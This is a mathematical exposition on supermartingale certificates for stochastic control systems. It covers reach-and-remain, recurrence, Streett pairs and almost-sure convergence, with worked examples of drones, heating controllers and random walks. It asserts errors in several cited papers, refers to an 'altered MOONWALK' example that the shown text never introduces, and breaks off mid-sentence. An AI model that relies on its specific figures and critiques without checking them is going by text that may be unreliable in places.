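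The geometric rule replaces the fixed fall c with a proportional one. At every state x outside T, the expected next value of V must be at most αV(x) for some α below 1, and V(x) must be at least some m > 0. The expected fall in V outside T is then at least (1 − α)m, so the geometric rule implies the additive one with c = (1 − α)m.

If the proportional fall holds at every state, including those in T, V almost surely tends to zero and the time bound can be much tighter. For the system x(t+1) = 0.1(1 + w(t))x(t) with standard Gaussian w, each step multiplies the average of V(x) = x² by 0.02. Starting from x = 10 with the target |x| ≤ 0.1, the additive rule bounds the expected number of steps outside the target by 100/0.0098, or about 10,200. But the probability of being outside after t steps is at most 0.02ᵗ × 100/0.01. Capping each of these bounds at 1 and adding them over all t, starting from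 t = 0, reduces the bound on the expected number of steps to about 3.1.

A system can also reach a set and remain in it under unbounded noise of constant strength if the set is unbounded. For the drone that climbs one metre per step with Gaussian gusts of standard deviation 1, the average of e⁻ˣ, where x is its height in metres, falls to 0.61 times its previous value at every step. Starting at 5 metres, the drone spends at most 0.017 steps below ground level on average, and eventually it stays above ground forever.

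### Part of a bounded target must be absorbing

However, Tkachev and Abate proved that when T is closed and bounded and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state, the probability of remaining in T forever is zero from every state if T has no absorbing subset. Because this holds from every state, the probability of reaching T and then remaining in it is also zero. Lechner and colleagues assume that the whole target is absorbing. This is stronger than necessary, but under these conditions some part of the target must be absorbing for reach-and-remain to have positive probability.

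The system does not have to enter that part. With proportional Gaussian noise, it settles in the region |x| ≤ 0.1, although the only bounded absorbing set is {0}, which it approaches but almost surely never reaches. Finding a bounded absorbing set and then proving that the system reaches it would fail here, but the geometric rule works.

Suppose V attains its minimum, as every continuous function does on a closed and bounded state space. From a state where V is lowest, the next value of V cannot be lower, and under the rules its expected value cannot be higher. The next value must therefore almost surely be the same, so the states where V is lowest must form an absorbing set.

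This excludes the most common choice of V. For the drone that halves its error, with gusts uniform on [−0.1, 0.1], V(x) = x² is zero at x = 0 and rises to 0.0033 on average after one step. It therefore violates the condition inside T, although the drone settles in |x| ≤ 0.3. V should be constant on an absorbing set. The interval |x| ≤ 0.2 is absorbing, and the distance to it at least halves at every step, so this distance is a valid certificate. The quadratic certificate that Chakarov and colleagues give for the two-room heating problem has the same defect, because it is zero at only one pair of temperatures and any noise there makes it rise. Their conclusion is probably still right, because the noise is small and bounded, but that certificate does not prove it.

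*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) derives a more general rule from a theorem of Robbins and Siegmund. The theorem concerns a nonnegative process that falls by U(t) and rises by W(t) on average at each step. Almost surely, if the rises have a finite sum, so do the falls. The additive rule is the special case in which V falls by c on average at each step outside T and never rises on average. The rises are then zero, so the falls have a finite sum and the system is almost surely outside T only finitely often.

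One of their examples is a room that loses heat to surroundings at 280 K, with random fluctuations of +0.1 or −0.1 K per step. The aim is for the temperature eventually to stay between 292 and 298 K. Their program found a linear controller whose closed loop works out at

x(t+1) = 0.95875 x(t) + 12.15 ± 0.1.

The temperature tends towards 294.5 K, and the fluctuations can keep it at most 2.4 K away. The interval from 292.1 to 297.0 K is therefore absorbing and lies inside the target.

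With fluctuations of 0.105 K, the same controller would almost surely let the temperature drop below 292 K infinitely often. From 294.5 K, the drop would take at least 133 steps, and the chance that 133 fluctuations in a row are all downward is about one in 10⁴⁰. The almost-sure property therefore fails, but the failure would never be observed in practice.

### When the average time outside is infinite

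For the additive rule with c = 1, a suitable V exists exactly when the expected number of steps outside T is finite from every starting state. This follows from a theorem in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2025) about a family of certificates that includes this rule. When that expected number is finite, it is itself such a V as a function of the starting state, just as a finite expected arrival time is a ranking supermartingale.

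Some systems settle almost surely even though this expectation is infinite. A slight change to one of Kura and Unno's examples gives such a system. From state 0, it jumps to 2 with probability 1/2, to 4 with probability 1/4, to 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. It then counts down one state at a time to 1 and stays there. The countdown always ends, so the system settles in {1}. But each of the infinitely many possible jumps adds at least half a step to the expected time outside {1}, so no additive certificate exists.

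Two functions used in order can handle this case. Let V₁ be 1 at state 0 and 0 elsewhere, and let V₂(x) = x. At state 0, V₁ falls by one, and V₂ may rise by any amount. At every later state outside the target, V₁ stays the same and V₂ falls by one. Kura and Unno call such certificates lexicographic, because earlier functions take priority over later ones, as letters do when words are sorted in a dictionary. They also define certificates whose values are whole probability distributions. These exist for every system that has the property almost surely, but Kura and Unno know of no algorithm that finds them.

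### Stabilizing ranking supermartingales

Ansaripour and colleagues wanted a certificate that a computer could learn as a neural network and then check. Their checker divides a closed and bounded state space into a grid and verifies a slightly stricter inequality at each grid point. To show that V does not rise on average, it would have to verify that V strictly falls on average. This cannot hold everywhere, because a continuous V has a minimum on such a space and cannot fall from there. They therefore imposed no condition on the drift where V is low.

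Let Δ be the greatest distance that the state can move in one step, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of V, so that V changes by at most LΔ per step. For some positive constants ε, M and δ, a *stabilizing ranking supermartingale* satisfies three conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. Wherever V(x) ≥ M, the expected next value of V is at most V(x) − ε.
3. At every state outside T, V(x) ≥ M + LΔ + δ.

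Let S be the set of states where V ≤ M, which lies well inside T. The argument in the paper has three parts. First, V falls by ε on average outside S, so the system almost surely reaches S from any state. Second, when the system steps out of S, V is at most M + LΔ. To leave T, V would have to climb a further δ while falling on average. By the maximal inequality, the probability of this is at most

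p = (M + LΔ) / (M + LΔ + δ) < 1.

Finally, if the system leaves T, it almost surely returns to S, and the same argument applies again. The paper concludes that the probability of more than N exits is at most pᴺ. This bound tends to zero as N grows, so the system would almost surely eventually remain in T.

### A chain that meets the conditions and never settles

The conclusion does not follow. Consider a chain on the states 0, 1, 2 and so on. From every state above 0, it moves up with probability 0.4 and down with probability 0.6. From 0, it moves up or stays, each with probability 0.5. The target is {0, 1, 2}. Take V(x) = x and M = Δ = δ = L = 1.

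V is never negative. At every state from 1 upwards, it falls by 0.2 on average, so the second condition holds with ε = 0.2. The lowest state outside the target is 3, and M + LΔ + δ is also 3, so the third condition holds.

Yet the chain leaves the target infinitely often. In the long run, it must cross from each state to the next as often as it crosses back. If π(k) is the share of time that it spends in state k, then 0.5π(0) = 0.6π(1), and 0.4π(k) = 0.6π(k+1) for every k from 1 upwards. Solving these equations gives:

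| State | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6% |
| 1 | 23.8% |
| 2 | 15.9% |
| 3 or higher, outside the target | 31.7% |

The paper also bounds the expected total number of steps outside the target. For this chain, starting from 0, the bound is 30 steps, but the chain spends about 317 of its first 1,000 steps outside, and the total grows without limit.

The proof wrongly extends a bound on one excursion from S to all of them, and the full version in the paper's appendix contains the same error. The maximal inequality bounds the probability that the system leaves T before it next returns to S. The proof uses this as a bound on the probability that the system ever leaves T after entering S. But a system that steps out of S and returns without leaving T can step out again, and each excursion is another chance to leave T.

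In the example, S is {0, 1} and p is 2/3. Each time the chain leaves S, it arrives at 2 and then moves on to 3 with probability 0.4, which is within the bound. After ten excursions, the probability that it is still in the target without ever having left is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The paper's second claim is that a chain in S has a probability of at most 2/3 of ever leaving the target, but the actual probability is 1. Multiplying the probabilities was valid for the altered MOONWALK because each descent had a 72 per cent chance of never ending.

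The failure can also occur when the state space is bounded and continuous. Let x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t), cut off at 0 and 10, with w uniform on [−1, 0.6], and let T contain the states below 3. The same V and constants satisfy all three conditions. From any state in T, six consecutive values of w above 0.5 carry the system out, so it almost surely leaves T infinitely often. The learning method of Ansaripour and colleagues allows systems like this one.

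Even the paper's own example of the definition is doubtful. According to its caption, the system can get from any state to any other with positive probability. If the probability of leaving T is at least some fixed positive number from every state in S, as is usually the case when S is bounded, then by Orey's theorem a system that keeps returning to S also keeps leaving T.

### What survives, and how to repair the theorem

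The first part of the argument is sound. The system almost surely reaches S from every state, in at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average, so it visits S infinitely often. The three conditions therefore prove that S is recurrent, and therefore that T is too. The bound p also holds for each separate excursion from S.

The networks that passed the check in the paper's experiments prove recurrence in the same way. The pendulum may well settle, since its disturbances are bounded and small, but these certificates do not prove that it does.

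The theorem holds if we also require that V not rise on average where V < M. In the example, V violates this condition at state 0, where it rises by 0.5. With the extra condition, V is a supermartingale at every state. From a state in S, the probability of ever leaving T is then at most M/(M + LΔ + δ), however many excursions the system makes, and the powers of this number bound the probability of repeated exits. A certificate that meets this condition also satisfies the additive rule, which bounds the expected number of steps outside T by V(x₀)/ε. This second bound requires neither the Lipschitz constant nor the gap δ.

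The grid method cannot check this extra condition, for the same reason that Ansaripour and colleagues left it out. When the disturbances are bounded, a program could instead look for a level a ≥ M such that the set where V ≤ a lies inside T and no possible disturbance can move the system out of that set. Interval arithmetic, which the method already uses to bound V over each grid cell, is suited to this check. If the program finds such a level, the system almost surely reaches the set and cannot leave it afterwards. This follows from applying the theorem of Lechner and colleagues to a part of the target that the program has shown to be absorbing.

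### Counting the steps outside

A barrier function can also prove reach-and-remain if we restate it as a safety property. We add to the state a counter N of the steps the system has spent outside T so far, and call a state unsafe once N reaches some number k. A system that never becomes unsafe spends fewer than k steps outside T, so it eventually remains in T.

Any V that satisfies the additive rule supplies the barrier function. At each step outside T, V falls by at least c on average and cN rises by c. Inside T, V does not rise on average and N stays the same. V + cN is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at V(x₀), and it is at least ck if N reaches k. By the maximal inequality,

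P(at least k steps outside T) ≤ V(x₀)/(ck).

The number that starts at 0.3 therefore has at most a 10 per cent probability of spending 931 or more steps outside T.

Co-Büchi barrier certificates are barrier functions designed to prove that a system reaches a set and then remains in it. *Co-Buchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023) develops them, and Ajeleye and Zamani published a version for stochastic control systems in 2024. For continuous time, *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) combines reaching, avoiding and staying in one certificate, with a required probability for each.

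## Returning infinitely often, and combining requirements

The right requirement for a repeated task is recurrence. A patrol robot, for example, must visit its charging dock infinitely often but may leave in between. Reach-and-remain is unsuitable because the robot could satisfy it by driving to the dock and staying there forever, without patrolling again. Recurrence is also the most a designer can require when noise makes staying impossible. The drone under Gaussian noise cannot stay within 0.3 metres of its mark forever, but it almost surely keeps coming back.

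### The recurrence rule

To prove recurrence of a target T, Chakarov and colleagues look for a function V and constants c > 0 and H ≥ 0 such that:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state x.
2. At every state outside T, the expected next value of V is at most V(x) − c.
3. At every state in T, the expected next value of V is at most V(x) + H.

The additive rule for reach-and-remain has the same conditions outside T. Inside T, that rule does not allow V to rise on average, whereas here V may rise by up to H.

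Outside T, V is a ranking supermartingale, so from any state x the system almost surely reaches T, in at most V(x)/c steps on average. By the Markov property, a system that almost surely reaches T from every state also visits T infinitely often.

H plays no part in this argument, but it determines how often the system returns. From a state x in T, V averages at most V(x) + H one step later, so

mean return time ≤ 1 + (V(x) + H)/c.

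H also gives a lower bound on the share of time spent in T. On average, V rises by at most H at each step in T and falls by at least c at each step outside. Since V cannot end up below zero,

c · E[steps outside T] ≤ V(x₀) + H · E[steps in T].

In the long run, the system therefore spends on average at least a share c/(c + H) of its time in T.

For the drone with Gaussian noise, V(x) = x² changes by 0.01 − 0.75x² per step on average. This average change is at most 0.01 inside the target, |x| ≤ 0.3, and at most −0.0575 outside it. The drone therefore returns to the target within 1.6 steps on average and spends at least 85 per cent of its time there. The true share is about 99 per cent. V rises on average at x = 0, which the additive rule for reach-and-remain forbids.

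### What the rule leaves unbounded

Absences from the target can be arbitrarily long even when the mean return time is finite. Once the drone is more than 0.3 metres to one side of its mark, it stays on that side for another step with probability at least 0.067. After any visit to the target, an absence of at least ten steps therefore begins with probability at least 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. The drone makes infinitely many visits, so absences of at least ten steps almost surely occur infinitely often, as do absences of any longer fixed length.

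This matters for a robot whose battery lasts 200 steps. If its trips take 20 steps on average, Markov's inequality only limits the probability that a trip lasts 200 steps or more to at most 10 per cent. If every trip has at least some fixed positive chance of lasting that long, the robot will almost surely run out of power eventually. To rule this out, the designer can add to the state a clock that counts the steps since the last visit to the dock, and require that the clock never reach 200. This is a remain property, so proving that it holds with certainty requires an absorbing set.

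The rule also ignores whatever V ignores. One of Chakarov and colleagues' examples has two coordinates:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ½y(t) + u₁(t),  y(t+1) = ½x(t) + y(t) − u₂(t),

where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian with mean −1 and variance 1. The certificate is V = max(x − y, 0). At each step the difference x − y halves and then shifts by −2 on average, so the system returns infinitely often to the region x − y ≤ 0.1. Meanwhile the sum x + y grows by half at every step, apart from some noise, and almost surely runs off to plus or minus infinity. The target is a half-plane, and the system keeps returning to it ever farther from where it started.

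### Positive and null recurrence

Recurrence is positive if the mean return time is finite, and null if the system returns almost surely but the mean return time is infinite. The standard example of null recurrence is the symmetric random walk on the integers. It visits 0 infinitely often, but on average only about 80 times in the first 10,000 steps and about 800 times in the first million, and the fraction of time it spends at 0 tends to zero. A robot that returned to its dock this way would satisfy a specification to return infinitely often, but its returns would become too rare for it to be useful.

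Kura and Unno use "null recurrent" for any system that returns almost surely, so in their terminology positive recurrence is a special case of null recurrence.

The recurrence rule bounds the mean return time, so it cannot prove recurrence when that mean is infinite (null recurrence). Other rules can, because any certificate for reaching T from every state also proves recurrence. One such certificate is the pair of functions that Kordabad and colleagues use for the random walk.

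### Two rooms, one controller and one function

Chakarov and colleagues use the two-room heating problem to show how the noise decides which property holds. The controller is the same throughout, and so is the function:

V(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 18.3)² + (x₂ − 18.8)².

This is the squared distance from a pair of temperatures close to where the rooms would settle without noise. The paper gives the following regions and bounds, with temperatures in °C.

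| | Uniform noise on [−0.01, 0.01] | Gaussian noise N(0, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Region for room 1 | 17.8 to 18.7 | 16.9 to 19.6 |
| Region for room 2 | 18.4 to 19.3 | 17.3 to 20.2 |
| Drift of V outside the region | at most −0.01V | at most −0.00006 |
| Drift of V inside the region | never positive | at most 0.25 |
| Conclusion | reach-and-remain | recurrence |

The entry "never positive" is wrong at the minimum of V. Noise of variance s² in each room makes V rise there by at least 2s², which is about 0.00007 for the uniform noise.

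Reach-and-remain still holds for the comfortable range of 17 to 22 °C and 16 to 23 °C, by a different argument. With the heaters at a constant setting, heat loss and the exchange between the rooms would shrink the distance from the settling point by about 3 per cent per step. Heaters that give less heat as a room warms strengthen this pull, provided they don't overreact. The noise can add at most 0.014 degrees to the distance per step. A disc of radius 1 degree around (18.3, 18.8) is therefore absorbing, since 0.97 + 0.014 is less than 1. V decreases outside the region in the table, so the temperatures almost surely reach that region, which lies inside the disc. The disc in turn lies inside the comfortable range. Whether the temperatures also settle in the narrower region depends on how strongly the heaters respond.

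Under Gaussian noise no bounded region is absorbing, so reach-and-remain fails and recurrence is the natural claim. The bound of 0.25 on the rise inside the region can be right only if 0.25 is the standard deviation of the noise. If it is the variance, as is usual in this notation, the noise alone raises V by 0.5. The conclusion holds either way, because any finite H will do. The constants make the return-time bound very loose. At the corner of the region where V is largest, V is 4.2, so the bound is (4.2 + 0.25)/0.00006, or about 74,000 steps.

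A more serious problem is that Chakarov and colleagues check the conditions only between 6 and 33 °C, and Gaussian noise will eventually carry the rooms out of that range. At very high temperatures, the heating prescribed by the degree-seven polynomial grows as the seventh power of the temperature, so a hot enough room gets hotter at every step without limit. From anywhere in the target region, a single disturbance has some fixed positive probability of starting this runaway heating. If the model is taken literally, the temperatures therefore almost surely stop returning to the target region at some point.

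Nobody heating a house would ever see this happen, but an almost-sure claim covers infinite time. Capping the heaters' output fixes the problem, because V then also falls on average at temperatures far outside the range that the paper checked. Every real heater has such a cap, and so does the controller that the polynomial approximates.

### Requirements of the form "if A keeps happening, so does B"

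Most specifications combine several requirements, and some are conditional. For example, a delivery robot should keep serving requests if requests keep arriving. A Streett pair (A, B) expresses such a condition using two sets of states. A trajectory satisfies the pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often, so a trajectory that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often.

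Recurrence and reach-and-remain are special cases:

| Requirement | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence of T | all states | T |
| Reach-and-remain in T | all states outside T | the empty set |
| Keep serving recurring requests | a request arrives | the robot serves a request |

Reach and remain depend on the beginning of a trajectory, so they need some memory. For "remain in S", we can add a flag to the state that goes up when the system first leaves S and never comes down. The pair is (flag up, empty set). A deterministic Streett automaton is a finite memory with fixed update rules and a list of Streett pairs. Such automata can express any ω-regular property. The closed loop and the memory together form a larger Markov process, and the property holds exactly when that process satisfies every pair on the list.

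A system can satisfy a pair by never visiting A. For example, a robot that blocks its own request channel satisfies the requirement in the third row of the table. A designer who wants the system to keep returning to A has to add that as a separate requirement.

An example from Abate and colleagues shows how easily a conditional requirement goes wrong. They ask for a heating controller that keeps a room below 310 K and also makes the room hot infinitely often if it is cold infinitely often. Cold means below 292 K and hot means above 298 K. With the controller that the paper reports, the temperature follows

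x(t+1) = 0.974375 x(t) + 7.3 ± 0.1.

The temperature starts at 280 K, climbs towards 284.9 K, and can never fluctuate above 289 K. The room is always cold and never hot, so this controller violates the requirement on every trajectory. A second controller, for a room with a safety override, fails in the same way because the temperature settles around 290 K and cannot exceed 295 K. The formula probably contains a misprint. If "hot" and "cold" are swapped, both controllers satisfy it, but only because the room never gets hot.

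### Streett supermartingales

A Streett supermartingale for the pair (A, B) is a nonnegative function V with constants ε > 0 and M > 0 such that the expected change of V over one step is

- at most −ε at states in A but not in B,
- at most M at states in B,
- at most 0 at all other states.

Abate and colleagues derive the proof from the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which says that almost surely, if the rises of such a function have a finite sum, so do its falls. Each visit to A outside B contributes a fall of ε, and each visit to B contributes a rise of M. So almost surely the system either visits A outside B only finitely often or visits B infinitely often, and in both cases it satisfies the pair. With the sets from the table, the recurrence conditions become the recurrence rule, and the reach-and-remain conditions become the additive rule.

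Several pairs need one function each. If each pair holds almost surely, they all hold together almost surely.

A requirement joined by "or" cannot be split up like this. Abate and colleagues give a process on the integers that starts at 0 and tosses a coin. On heads it counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and on tails it runs through the odd negative numbers. The requirement is that the process visits even numbers infinitely often or eventually stays negative. Each alternative has probability one half, so neither can be proved to hold almost surely. But the combined requirement is a single Streett pair, where A is the set of non-negative integers and B is the set of even numbers. Let V be 1 at odd numbers and 0 at even ones. V falls by 1 at positive odd numbers, stays level at negative odd numbers, and rises only at even numbers, where a rise is allowed. This proves that the combined requirement holds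 with probability one.

The conditions on V need to hold only in a supporting invariant, which is an absorbing set (one the system never leaves) that contains the starting state. The supporting invariant also establishes the safety part of a combined requirement. In another of Abate and colleagues' examples, the system is x(t+1) = κx(t) + w(t), with x(0) = 100 and w uniform on [−0.1, 0.1]. The designer chooses κ so that x eventually stays between −1 and 1 and never drops below −1 before that.

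The memory for this requirement has three values: *approaching*, *settled* and *failed*. At each step it becomes *approaching* if x ≥ 1, *settled* if −1 ≤ x < 1, and *failed*, permanently, if x < −1. The Streett pair requires the memory to be *approaching* or *failed* only finitely often. For κ = 0.5, the proof consists of two pieces:

- V is x + 1 while the memory is *approaching* and 0 otherwise.
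- The supporting invariant requires x ≥ −0.2 while *approaching* and −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 while *settled*, and it excludes *failed* altogether.

While the memory is *approaching* and x ≥ 1, V falls by 0.5x on average, which is at least 0.5. If x is below 1, the memory switches to *settled* and V drops from at least 0.8 to 0. No function V could fall as required in *failed*, because the system would stay there and V would have to fall forever. The invariant therefore has to show that the system never gets there. It does, because from any x ≥ −0.2 the next value is at least −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2.

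The policy can also have memory. In 17 seconds, Abate and colleagues' program found a controller with one bit of memory for the requirement that x reach 100 or more infinitely often if it drops to 0 or below infinitely often. Apart from noise, x rises by 56 per step while the bit is 1 and falls by 1 per step while the bit is 0. The bit switches to 0 once x exceeds 112, and back to 1 once x has dropped to 102. A charging robot behaves similarly, charging until its battery is full enough and then working until the battery is low.

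### Orey's theorem and the cases it misses

Finding a Streett supermartingale is enough to prove that a system satisfies a Streett pair almost surely, but some systems satisfy a pair almost surely and have no Streett supermartingale. This proof rule is therefore not complete, meaning that it cannot prove the property for every system that has it.

Orey's theorem proves some pairs without averages. It requires a fixed positive probability of later visiting B from every state in A, but a pair can hold without this condition. For example, suppose a robot tosses a coin at the start. On heads, it alternates forever between receiving a request and serving it. On tails, it receives one request that it cannot serve and then idles forever. The robot satisfies the pair (request, service) on every trajectory, but the probability of a later service from the unserved request is zero, so Orey's theorem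 does not apply.

Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and Roy (2026) repair this in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* by letting the robot's idling count as an alternative to service. They call a set J outside A an absorbing region if, from every state in J, the probability of ever returning to A is at most some fixed γ < 1. Despite the name, this is much weaker than an absorbing set. The system may leave J and may even go back to A, as long as its chance of doing so stays below γ. Their theorem, for a single pair and with probability one, reads:

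If from every state the system almost surely later visits B or J, it almost surely satisfies (A, B).

The proof recomputes the probability of returning to A as the system runs. This probability almost surely tends to 1 on trajectories that visit A infinitely often and to 0 on the others. By assumption, the system visits B or J infinitely often. If it visits B infinitely often, it satisfies the pair. If it visits J infinitely often, the return probability is at most γ infinitely often, so it cannot tend to 1. The system then visits A only finitely often, which also satisfies the pair.

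The same fact shows that a suitable J always exists if the pair holds almost surely from every state. Let J be the set of states outside A from which the probability of returning to A is at most one half. If a trajectory visits A only finitely often, its probability of returning to A tends to 0, so it ends up in J. If it visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often, because the pair holds. The system therefore almost surely visits B or J.

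If the pair holds almost surely from the starting state but not from all others, the argument works inside the set I of states from which it does hold almost surely. The system almost surely never leaves I. If the pair holds only with some probability p, the same argument works on regions I where the system stays forever with probability arbitrarily close to p. Suppose the robot had a third possible outcome, with probability one third, of entering a state where it receives the same request at every step and never serves it. Leaving that state out of I proves that the pair holds with probability at least two thirds, which is the exact probability.

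### The lending casino

The gambler who may borrow without limit shows what the decomposition adds. This gambler is solvent only finitely often, but no Streett supermartingale can prove it. For this claim, A contains all wealth levels from 0 upwards and B is empty, so V would have to bound the expected number of solvent steps. No finite bound exists, because a solvent gambler takes infinitely long on average to fall into debt.

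Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues take J to be the set of all debts. With ε = 0.1 as before, the gambler recovers from any debt with probability at most 0.82, so J is an absorbing region with γ = 0.82. The theorem applies because a solvent gambler almost surely falls into debt. The gambler almost surely has finitely many spells of solvency, 5.5 on average including the first, although the expected length of each is infinite.

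Two simple functions certify all this:

- One equals 1 while the gambler is solvent and (9/11)ᵏ at a debt of k dollars. It does not rise on average in debt, so by the maximal inequality it bounds the probability of recovery.
- The other is the gambler's wealth plus one while solvent, and 0 in debt. While the gambler is solvent, it stays level on average and falls by 1 with probability one half at every step, which is enough to prove that debt is certain.

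### What holds for continuous states

Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues prove the decomposition for any state space, including continuous ones. If a closed loop satisfies a list of Streett pairs almost surely, suitable regions exist. A certificate that J is an absorbing region also always exists, because the function that gives each state's probability of ever reaching A is such a certificate.

We still have to certify that the system almost surely reaches B or J. For this, the paper uses two earlier rules for proving that programs terminate, one of them from Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana. Both are known to be complete for countable state spaces, such as the integers. So for countable systems, every ω-regular property that holds almost surely has a proof made of ordinary real-valued functions. The paper leaves open whether the same is true for continuous state spaces, such as that of a robot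 whose position is a real number. Any complete rule for reaching in continuous spaces would settle this, because the rest of the argument already covers those spaces.

### How far each certificate reaches

Kura and Unno compare certificates by the systems they can handle. Their simplest example has no randomness. A robot leaves its dock for one step, then two, then three, and so on. It visits the dock infinitely often, but the recurrence rule cannot prove this. After k trips, the robot has spent about k²/2 steps away, so its share of time at the dock tends to zero. The rule would require that share to be at least c/(c + H) in the long run.

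The obstacle is the bound on how much the function may rise inside the target. The proof of recurrence never used this bound, and Kura and Unno drop it. The expected value of their generalised Streett supermartingale must fall by at least 1 at each step from a state in A outside B, must not rise from states outside both sets, and may change by any amount from states in B. For the robot, the number of steps left in the current trip works, even though it rises by more at each departure. Such a function exists exactly when, from every state, the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite.

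Beyond that point, one function is not enough. Each row of the table gives an example that its certificate cannot prove but the next row's certificate can. The exception is the random walk, which needs a certificate from one of the last two rows.

| Certificate | What it consists of | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Streett supermartingale | one function with a bounded rise in B | the robot with ever longer trips |
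| Generalised Streett supermartingale | one function, unrestricted in B | a chain that jumps to 2, 4, 8, … with probability ½, ¼, ⅛, … and counts down |
| Lexicographic version | several functions in order of priority | recurrence of the symmetric random walk |
| Distribution-valued version | a probability distribution at each state | nothing |
| Absorbing regions | sets of states and several functions | nothing, if the state space is countable |

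Certificates that can prove more are harder to find by computer. Kura and Unno's program searches for a form equivalent to the lexicographic version. Using linear functions, it solved all eight of their test problems in under 12 seconds each. However, they supplied the invariants by hand and left out the problems that also required finding a controller. Abate and colleagues' program finds the controller, the invariant and the Streett supermartingale together, in under 30 seconds on problems with one or two variables. Nobody has yet automated the search for absorbing regions.

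## Approaching a goal asymptotically

Recurrence and reach-and-remain concern a target of fixed size. Almost-sure asymptotic approach instead requires the distance to the goal, which may be a point or a set, to tend to zero with probability one.

A system's state can approach a set while growing without bound along it. Chakarov and colleagues describe a system with two coordinates, x and y, that follows one of two update rules, chosen at random at each step. One rule multiplies x − y by 0.27 and the other by 0.4, so the state approaches the line x = y from every starting point. But from x = y = 10, both coordinates more than triple at the next step and then grow faster and faster.

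### Other properties called stability

Three other properties also go by the name of stability:

- **Stability in probability.** The system probably stays close to the goal if it starts close enough. Qin, Cao and Anderson (2019), in *Lyapunov Criterion for Stochastic Systems and Its Applications in Distributed Computation*, require that for every distance r, the probability of ever being farther than r from the goal tends to zero as the starting point approaches the goal.
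- **Convergence of moments.** The average of some power of the distance tends to zero. For the second power, this is mean-square convergence.
- **Convergence in distribution.** The probabilities of finding the state in various places settle down to the same steady spread from every starting point.

Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, distinguishes almost-sure convergence, a property of the path, from convergence of moments, a property of distributions. Averages over many runs can settle even while every run keeps moving.

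Five examples, all with the goal 0, separate these properties from almost-sure convergence and from one another.

The drone that halves its error under Gaussian gusts settles into a steady spread but keeps leaving its target, even from a perfect start.

The random number that moves from y to y² or 2y − y² is likely to stay near 0 if it starts there. If it starts at 0.01, its chance of ever reaching 0.5 is at most 2 per cent. But from the same start it converges to 1 with probability 0.01, so convergence to 0 is not almost sure.

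A hypothetical docking robot drives straight into the dock from 1 metre or more away, but if it is closer than that and not yet docked, it first backs off to 1 metre. It docks within two steps from any start. But it is not stable in probability, because it first moves out to 1 metre however close to the dock it starts.

In the betting game that multiplies a fortune by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, the fortune almost surely tends to zero, but its mean square grows by about 30 per cent per round.

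Suppose a drone stays at its target, except that at step t a sensor fault puts it 1 metre away with probability 1/t, independently of earlier faults. Its mean-square distance from the target is 1/t, which tends to zero. But the chance of no fault from step n+1 to step N is n/N, which tends to zero as N grows, so the faults almost surely never end.

| System | Approaches 0 almost surely | Stays close if started close | Mean square tends to 0 | Same steady distribution from every start |
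|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in Gaussian gusts | no | no | no | yes |
| Random number y | no | yes | no | no |
| Docking robot | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Betting game | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Drone with sensor faults | no | no | yes | yes |

Every row with a "yes" in the first or third column also has a "yes" in the last. This holds in general, because both kinds of convergence concentrate the distribution at the goal.

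Mean-square convergence does imply almost-sure convergence if the mean squares shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If the fault probabilities were 1/t² instead of 1/t, the faults would almost surely stop. *Robust stabilization of hyperbolic PDE-ODE systems via Neural Operator-approximated gain kernels* (2025) proves exponential mean-square convergence for a controller that relies on a neural network's approximation. The system's parameters vary at random, and the proof requires both this variation and the network's error to be small. If we read the state at regular intervals, the exponentially shrinking mean squares have a finite sum, so the readings also converge almost surely.

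In the other direction, the choice of power matters. Carkovs and Šadurskis prove in *Equilibrium Stochastic Stabilitys of Markov Dynamical Systems* that a linear Markov system is asymptotically stable in their stochastic sense exactly when the average of |x|ᵖ shrinks exponentially for all small enough p > 0. In the betting game, this average shrinks only for p up to about one half.

### Shrinking by a fixed factor

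The simplest certificate for convergence is a function V with V(x) ≥ 0 at every state and a constant α between 0 and 1 such that

E[V(next state)] ≤ αV(x) at every state x.

Then V tends to zero almost surely. To prove this, let M(t) = V(x(t))/αᵗ. At each step, V shrinks on average by at least the factor α, and αᵗ shrinks by exactly that factor, so M is a nonnegative supermartingale and converges almost surely to a finite limit. Since V(x(t)) = αᵗM(t) and αᵗ tends to zero, V also tends to zero almost surely.

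The maximal inequality, applied to M, adds a bound on the speed of convergence. For any K > 1, with probability at least 1 − 1/K,

V(x(t)) < K · V(x(0)) · αᵗ at every step t.

For the system x(t+1) = 0.1(1 + w(t))x(t) with standard Gaussian w and V(x) = x², α is 0.02 because E[(1 + w)²] = 2. If the system starts at x = 10 and K = 100, |x(t)| stays below 100 · 0.1414ᵗ at every step with probability at least 99 per cent. This bound is less than 0.006 after five steps and less than 4 × 10⁻⁷ after ten.

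The method works the same way in several dimensions. Another example from Chakarov and colleagues is

x(t+1) = 0.5(x + y) + 0.4u₁r,  y(t+1) = 0.5(x − y) + 0.4u₂r,

where r is the distance from the origin and u₁ and u₂ are standard Gaussian. With V = x² + y², the deterministic part contributes 0.5V and the noise 2 · 0.4² · V = 0.32V, so α = 0.82.

The theorem fails for α = 1, because the random number y has the same average at every step but can converge to 1. Chakarov and colleagues use a different example, a number below 1 that doubles or halves with equal probability, but it does not fit because its average rises by a quarter at each step. Their example for the other condition is sound. A number that keeps its sign with probability 2/3 and flips it with probability 1/3 has an average that shrinks to a third at each step, but its size never changes. V(x) = x cannot be used to prove convergence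 here because it can be negative.

A system can converge even if some steps make matters much worse. In one of Kushner's examples, a controller receives readings at irregular times and steers by the latest one. The state obeys dx/dt = −ax − Ke, where e is the last reading, so a gap of Δ between readings multiplies x by

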